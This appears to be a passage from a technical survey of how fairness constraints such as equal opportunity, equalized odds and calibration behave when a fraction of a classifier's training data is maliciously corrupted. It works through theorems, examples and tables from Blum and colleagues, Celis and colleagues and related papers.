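An example shows why the theorem needs it. Let A and B each be half of the population. Half of A is positive, but B's positives are only a fraction α of the whole population. The benchmark h* is again perfect. The adversary turns the marked records into positively labeled members of B that look like B's negatives. These false records slightly outnumber B's genuine positives, so h*'s apparent true positive rate in B falls to just under one half.

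The learner can accept all of B, which misclassifies almost half of the population, or reject about half of A's positives. A's positives are 25% of the population, so the second option misclassifies about 12.5%. A mixture of the two is no better than the second option. The loss is therefore at least 12.5% however small α is, because a smaller α also leaves fewer genuine positives for the adversary to outweigh. This contradicts the conference version's statement of Theorem 6.

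Moving the boundary between the proof's two cases from √α to √(cα) makes the role of c clearer. The same argument then gives a loss of order √(cα), which is better than c√α. In the worked example, positives are a share 2α of B, so c is 1/(2α) and cα is one half. The bound therefore no longer shrinks with α, which is consistent with the 12.5% loss. Even where the assumption holds, the guarantee can be weak in practice. With c = 20, the original bound is 80√α, which is below 100% only if α is under about 0.016%.

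Blum and colleagues call the assumption mild because some fairness rules don't make sense when positives or negatives are too rare in a group. But equalizing true positive rates seems to make sense even when positives are rare. In screening for a disease that affects one person in a thousand, the true positive rate is the share of sick people whom the test detects, and hospitals have good reason to want it equal across groups.

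The loss of accuracy can be large only if positives are rare in one group and common in another. If they are rare in both, the learner can reject everyone, which satisfies equal opportunity with a true positive rate of zero and makes few mistakes. Accuracy is a poor measure of such a classifier because the classifier misses every positive case.

### A loss proportional to α on a fixed population

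In *Optimal Fair Learning Robust to Adversarial Distribution Shift*, Agarwal, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) reach a conclusion that at first seems to conflict with Theorem 7. They study the most accurate fair classifier among all possible classifiers, rather than the best in a given class. They show that if this classifier can be randomized, its accuracy is robust to malicious noise under demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality. Predictive equality requires equal false positive rates, the share of truly negative people whom the classifier accepts. It is equal opportunity with the two labels swapped.

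A lay summary of *Optimal Fair Learning Robust to Adversarial Distribution Shift* explains robustness with two hospitals. If their patient populations are similar, the best fair classifier for one has about the same accuracy as the best fair classifier for the other. More precisely, accuracy is Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most a constant times the change in the distribution. That would make the loss O(α), whereas Theorem 7 gives a loss of order √α.

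The two results are compatible if the constant can depend on the population. In Theorem 7, the population changes with α because B's share is √α. The next table compares this population with one in which B's share stays at 10%. The attack is the same, and half of each group is still positive.

| α | Loss when B's share is √α | Loss when B's share is 10% | Loss when B's share is 10%, deterministic classifiers only |
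|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.88% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.09% | 5% |

With B fixed at 10%, accepting all of B is the best option only while α is above about 0.6%. Below that, lowering A's rate slightly gives a smaller loss, about 9α. The 9 is the ratio of A's positives to B's, 45% to 5%. In Theorem 7's population this ratio is about 1/√α, which grows without limit as α shrinks. So under equal opportunity, no single constant multiple of α bounds the loss for every population, and any valid constant must get larger when one group's positives are scarce relative to the other's. By symmetry, the same holds for predictive equality, with negatives in place of positives. Under demographic parity, the loss is at most about 4α whatever the groups' sizes.

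Which result is more useful depends on what a person knows about the population. A bank that knows roughly how many creditworthy applicants each group contains can work out its own constant, and may find that a little corruption reduces accuracy only slightly. Someone who must promise a level of accuracy before seeing the population has only the √α guarantee, and even that requires a lower limit on the share of positives.

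The last column of the table shows why Agarwal and colleagues need randomization. They prove that robustness fails for deterministic classifiers. On the four-point population, a deterministic classifier passes the test only if it treats x₁, x₃ and x₄ the same way. The best such classifier accepts all three, and its loss stays at 5% however small α is.

Little randomness is needed. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the best randomized fair classifier uses chance on at most one description. In the table's third column, for example, when α is 0.1% or less, the classifier randomizes only at x₁, where it rejects at most about 2% of applicants. The moral objections to lotteries remain, since the people it turns away are all creditworthy members of A.

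### When the same rule helps

All the damage so far depends on where the adversary puts the false positives. In an earlier paper, *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019), Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl studied corruption without an adversary and found that equal opportunity could make a classifier more accurate. They assume that the training data for group A are sound but that the data for group B are biased, because some of B's members are missing or because whoever labeled the data was prejudiced against them.

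Sharma (2026), in *On Recovering Fair and Accurate Classifiers with Imperfect Distributions*, describes the bias as a two-step process. First, only a fraction βp of B's positives and a fraction βn of its negatives enter the data. Then a random fraction ν of the remaining positives get the label "no".

Both steps treat all of B's positives alike, so those that keep their label are a random sample of B's true positives. Every classifier therefore has the same true positive rate in the biased data as in the real population, and if h* was fair before, it still looks fair. Malicious noise does not guarantee this, because the adversary can put all its fake positive examples where h* rejects.

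Suppose that h* accepts the same share of both groups and that, because people are partly unpredictable, 10% of true labels disagree with it. Of 1,000 members of B whom h* accepts, 900 are positive and 100 are negative. If βp is 20%, βn is 100% and ν is 30%, the data contain 180 of the positives and all 100 negatives, and 54 of those positives are mislabeled. This leaves 126 people labeled positive and 154 labeled negative. A learner without a fairness rule will reject them all, along with the rest of B, because rejecting them makes 28 fewer apparent mistakes than accepting them.

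Under equal opportunity, rejecting all of B means rejecting all of A too. Among 1,000 members of A whom h* accepts, 900 are positive, so rejecting them all adds a net 800 mistakes. The learner therefore keeps h*, unless B is almost 29 times as large as A. The rule improves accuracy here because it ties decisions about B to the sound data about A. Under malicious noise, the same link lets the adversary use false records about B to force mistakes in A.

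Blum and Stangl proved that this kind of recovery is possible for stylized populations like the one above, where each label is wrong with the same probability, if the population and the amount of bias meet simple conditions. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extended this result to any population and any class of classifiers, provided that the most accurate classifier in the class is fair and robust and the bias parameters meet similar conditions.

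Massart noise falls between random bias and a malicious adversary. The chance of a wrong label can vary from one description to another, but it always stays below some limit under one half. Blum and colleagues suggested using it to connect the two lines of work, and Sharma's thesis includes a recovery result for populations with this noise. The thesis also reports simulations of widely used fair classifiers on data with varying amounts of bias. Methods that are equivalent in theory behaved differently in these simulations, and some failed to reduce unfairness at all.

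## Equalized odds, predictive parity, minimax fairness and calibration

Under equal opportunity, a learner facing a small, corrupted group B can accept everyone in it without changing its predictions for group A, which helps keep the loss to order √α. Blum and colleagues show that under some other fairness rules, which prevent this strategy, the adversary can force a loss that stays large however small α is. The same attack works against each of these rules.

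### Copying a group with its labels reversed

In this section's running example, α is 1% and B is 1% of the population. Half of each group is truly positive, and the benchmark classifier h* makes no mistakes. Genuine members of B make up 0.99% of the corrupted data, so the adversary's 1% is enough to add a copy of every record in B with the opposite label. Every description in B then appears equally often with a positive label and a negative one.

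No classifier can now distinguish B's positives from its negatives. If every true label in B were reversed, the genuine and false records would swap roles, and the learner would receive the same data. Any algorithm therefore misclassifies at least half of B, on average, on at least one of these two populations. This is Kearns and Li's method of induced distributions, applied to a single group.

The damage inside B affects at most 1% of all decisions. Any larger loss comes from a fairness rule that makes decisions about A depend on B.

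### Equalized odds

Equalized odds requires both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, so it combines equal opportunity with predictive equality. Suppose a classifier accepts a share p of B. After the attack, B's apparent positives have the same descriptions as its apparent negatives, so both of B's apparent rates equal p, and both of A's rates must equal p too. The classifier then rejects a share 1−p of A's positives and accepts a share p of its negatives. Its error in A is

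(1−p)/2 + p/2 = 50%.

This holds for every p, so randomization doesn't help. Since A is 99% of the population, the loss is at least 49.5% (Theorem 8).

The learner has sound data about A and could classify it perfectly. Equal opportunity alone would allow this if the learner accepted everyone in B, and predictive equality alone would allow it if the learner rejected everyone in B. Either option misclassifies only half of B, or 0.5% of the population. Equalized odds imposes both conditions, so accepting everyone in B means accepting everyone in A as well.

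Relaxing the rule helps much less here than it did for demographic parity and equal opportunity, where the learner could keep h* with a tolerance of 12 or 17 points. If each rate may differ by up to 10 points between the groups, A's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most 20 points, and the error in A is still at least 40%.

The loss depends on how evenly A's labels are split. If only 10% of A were positive, the learner could reject everybody and be wrong about 10% of A. This loss is smaller, but it still doesn't shrink with α.

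### Predictive parity

Predictive parity requires the people a classifier accepts to be equally likely to be truly positive in each group. For a bank, the same share of approved borrowers must repay in group A as in group B. The classifier must also accept somebody in each group, or the learner could reject all of B and keep its perfect decisions in A.

After the attack, half of the people the classifier accepts in B appear positive, no matter whom it accepts. The people it accepts in A must therefore also be half positive and half negative. If it accepts positives amounting to a share a of group A, it must accept the same share of negatives. It then misses positives amounting to 1/2 − a of the group and wrongly accepts a, so its error is again 50% (Theorem 10).

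Blum and colleagues use a base rate of one half, so half of each group is positive. In the same calculation with other base rates, the error in A still equals A's share of positives. If 90% of A were positive, the learner would have to be wrong about 90% of A. Accepting everyone in A would cut the error to 10%, but this would break the rule because 90% of the people accepted in A would be positive, against an apparent 50% in B.

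### Why calibration escapes

Calibration, as a fairness rule, requires a predictor's scores to match the observed frequencies within each group. The benchmark h* gives each person their true probability of being positive, grouped into a finite set of scores, or bins. Blum and colleagues measure the loss as the average distance between the learner's scores and those of h*.

In the running example, h* scores B's positives at 100% and its negatives at 0%. After the attack, each of these bins appears half positive in B, so the learner changes both scores to 50%. The scores in B are now off by 50 points, which adds 0.5 points to the average error over the whole population. The learner leaves the scores in A unchanged because the rule doesn't require the two groups to have the same scores.

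In the general proof, the learner repairs each group's bins by replacing each score r with r̂, the share of positives among the group's corrupted records in that bin. If false records make up a fraction f of the bin, r̂ differs from r by at most f. Weighted by bin size, these shifts total at most α/(1−α), so the loss is O(α) (Theorem 12).

The theorem assumes that the learner can redraw its bins after the adversary attacks. Otherwise, there may be no calibrated predictor. If the only permitted scores were 0% and 100%, nobody in B could get a calibrated score after the attack, because every subset of B would appear half positive. Adding a 50% bin would defeat this attack, but if B were slightly smaller, the adversary could make every description appear 40% positive instead.

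Hu, Peale and Shen (2024), in *Multigroup Robustness*, make this separation between groups a goal, so that the average prediction for each group changes only as much as that group's data have changed. With a few groups that don't overlap, training a separate model for each is enough, although each model then learns from less data. For many overlapping groups, they adjust an existing model until it is multiaccurate for all of them. They also prove that any useful learner with their robustness property must be multiaccurate. In experiments on census data, standard models did not protect groups from corruption in other groups' data, but the adjustment did, without reducing accuracy.

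Separation protects group A but not group B, whose members now all have the same score. A lender that approves only applicants who score above 60% would reject everyone in B, including those certain to repay.

### Parity calibration

Blum and colleagues define parity calibration to remove the flexibility that protects ordinary calibration from the noise. It requires a predictor to be calibrated in each group and to give each score to the same share of each group. This extends demographic parity from yes-or-no decisions to scores.

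After the attack, 50% is the only calibrated score for anyone in B. The learner must therefore give everyone in A a score of 50% too. This score is calibrated because half of A is positive, but it doesn't distinguish between people. The loss is again constant, even though the learner may redraw its bins (Theorem 14).

Parity calibration is more fragile than the theorem suggests. A calibrated predictor's average score in a group equals the group's share of positives, so two groups with the same mix of scores must have the same share of positives. An adversary who adds positive records to B makes the apparent shares unequal, and then no predictor satisfies the rule. In a finite dataset, one false record or ordinary sampling variation could be enough. Blum and colleagues say that parity calibration needs more study before anyone uses it in sensitive settings.

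### Minimax fairness

Minimax fairness measures a classifier by its error in the group where that error is highest. In one version, the learner minimizes overall error while keeping every group's error below a limit γ. Blum and colleagues discuss this rule only briefly and informally. If B's share is of order α, the adversary can raise B's error to a constant, so the learner can't match the worst-group error that was possible on clean data. In the running example, h* has no error in either group, but no learner can guarantee an error below 50% in B.

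Blum and colleagues list minimax fairness with the rules that have a constant loss, but its loss is of a different kind. A learner that minimizes the worst group's error can still classify A perfectly, and its overall error rises by only about 0.5%. Requiring equal error rates would raise overall error far more, because B's apparent error is 50% for every classifier, so the learner would have to make A's error 50% too. Blum and colleagues describe equal error rates as a special case of minimax fairness, but the two rules affect A very differently in this example.

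### How small must the group be?

All these constructions let B shrink along with α. If B is larger, the adversary can copy only part of it. Suppose it divides its false records equally between B's positives relabeled no and B's negatives relabeled yes. With r as B's share of the population, the false fraction of both B's apparent positives and its apparent negatives is

s = α / ((1−α)r + α).

Even h* then has an apparent true positive rate of 1−s and an apparent false positive rate of s in B. Equalized odds requires the same rates in A, so the learner must misclassify a share s of A. The next table gives the resulting loss, (1−r)s, for groups that are half positive. When B is so small that the adversary has more records than it needs, it adds only one copy of each record in B.

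| B's share of population | Loss when α is 1% | Loss when α is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49.95% | 49.95% |
| 1% | 49.5% | 9.0% |
| 5% | 16.0% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 0.89% |
| 50% | 0.99% | 0.10% |

For a group of fixed size, the loss from this attack is proportional to α, at roughly α/r, once α is small enough, much as under equal opportunity. The constant loss therefore matters mainly when an institution applies a rule to many narrow groups, such as combinations of age, sex and ethnicity, because some of them may contain fewer people than the dataset has errors.

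Equalized odds can greatly increase error even when neither group is small, if the classifier can't see group membership. Van Rooyen (2026), in *Beyond Blackwell*, considers two groups of equal size and a classifier that sees only a yes-or-no signal of each person's true label. The signal is always right for one group and wrong with probability 2ε for the other. Without a fairness rule, following the signal gives an error of ε. Under equalized odds, the classifier must ignore the signal, and its error is 50% for every ε between 0 and one half. If the same amount of noise is spread evenly over both groups, the error under equalized odds is ε.

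The noise in this example affects what the classifier observes, but the same algebra also applies to noisy training data. Suppose groups A and B are equally large, and in both groups one description is always positive and another always negative. The adversary adds a few records of B with the negative description and a positive label. A classifier that applies the same rule to both groups can then have equal apparent true positive rates only if it accepts the two descriptions equally often, which gives an error of 50%. Even equal opportunity therefore causes a constant loss here. Blum and colleagues avoid this by letting the classifier use group membership. Unlike the copying attack, this attack also fails if the fairness constraint allows a small gap between the groups' true positive rates.

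### Guarantees with a minimum size

In *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi assume a minimum size from the start. Their adversary can alter only people's recorded groups, but it sees the whole sample and chooses which records to alter, up to a fraction η of them. Their main guarantee also holds under nasty noise.

They measure fairness as the lowest group rate divided by the highest, and require this ratio to be at least τ, such as 0.8. The minimum size, λ, applies to the people who count toward each group's rate, which under demographic parity are the group members whom the best fair classifier accepts. If the smallest group is 20% of the population and the classifier accepts at least half of every group, λ can be 10%.

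The learner minimizes error on the corrupted data under two constraints. First, the fairness ratio on that data must meet a threshold, which is lowered slightly so that the best fair classifier still passes. Second, the people in each group who count toward the rate must make up at least about λ−η of the data. This excludes classifiers that look fair only because of a few records that the adversary could have altered.

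With enough data and η below λ/2, the learner's error is at most about 2η above that of the best fair classifier, and its fairness ratio falls short of τ by at most about 8ητ/(λ−2η). Both guarantees apply to the clean distribution, whereas Blum and colleagues require fairness only on the corrupted one. The guarantees also cover equalized odds, as two constraints at once, and the false discovery rate, which is the share of accepted people who are truly negative. They are consistent with the constant losses above because a group no larger than the corruption rate can't satisfy the condition on λ.

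However, the fairness guarantee can be weak. With τ at 0.8, λ at 10% and η at 0.1%, the ratio is at least about 0.73. With η at 1%, the bound permits a shortfall of 0.8 from τ, so the ratio could be zero.

Celis and colleagues prove that, for demographic parity and all but very simple classes of classifiers, no algorithm can guarantee an excess error below η. Their own algorithm achieves 2η. Their limit on fairness, described under demographic parity, matches their guarantee up to a constant factor. Without a minimum size and with τ = 0.8, no algorithm can guarantee both an error less than 50 percentage points above the best and a fairness ratio above 0.5, however slight the corruption.

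They also ran experiments under demographic parity. On 1,000 synthetic records in two equal groups, an older method designed for random errors in the recorded group was almost perfectly accurate without corruption. Its accuracy fell to 86% when 3% of the records were altered and to 80% when 5% were altered. The new method stayed above 99% in both cases, and both methods kept the ratio near 0.8.

The results on real data were less clear-cut. Celis and colleagues used 6,172 records from COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending, with gender as the group and 3.5% of the records altered. Against one adversary, a classifier trained without a fairness rule had an accuracy of 67% and a ratio of 0.80, the new method had 60% and 0.92, and an older method had 65% and 0.87. Against a second adversary, the new method beat the older one on both measures, with 61% and 0.91 against 58% and 0.83, but another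 method had a ratio of 0.97 with 57% accuracy. Neither adversary was meant to be the worst possible, so the experiments don't test the guarantees in the worst case.

### Should every group drop to the level of the worst-served?

Guessing at random for everybody satisfies equalized odds, and after the copying attack the learner can do no better. Blum and colleagues point out that there can be a reason for a fairness rule to hold all groups to a lower level of performance, absurd as the result looks. If a bank can't predict well for A until it predicts well for B, it has a strong motive to collect better data about B. In the running example, checking 1% of the customers would correct almost half of all decisions. Under calibration the bank has much less incentive and may never investigate, because scoring everyone in B at 50% lowers its accuracy by only 0.5 points.

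On the other side, Blum and colleagues argue that a fairness rule's results should get worse only gradually as the data do, because people will use such rules where data are unreliable. A rule that fails when 1% of the records are false is poorly suited to that use. The motive to improve the data works only if the bank can find and fix the errors. An adversary could corrupt the new records too, and until the bank succeeds, A's members are harmed by errors in other people's records. A bank facing a 49.5% loss might also find it cheaper to drop the rule or stop serving B.

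The argument for pressure is strongest when the institution controls how it collects its data and can check the data against a trusted source. When outsiders supply the records, anyone who wants to harm the institution can easily use the same pressure to do so.
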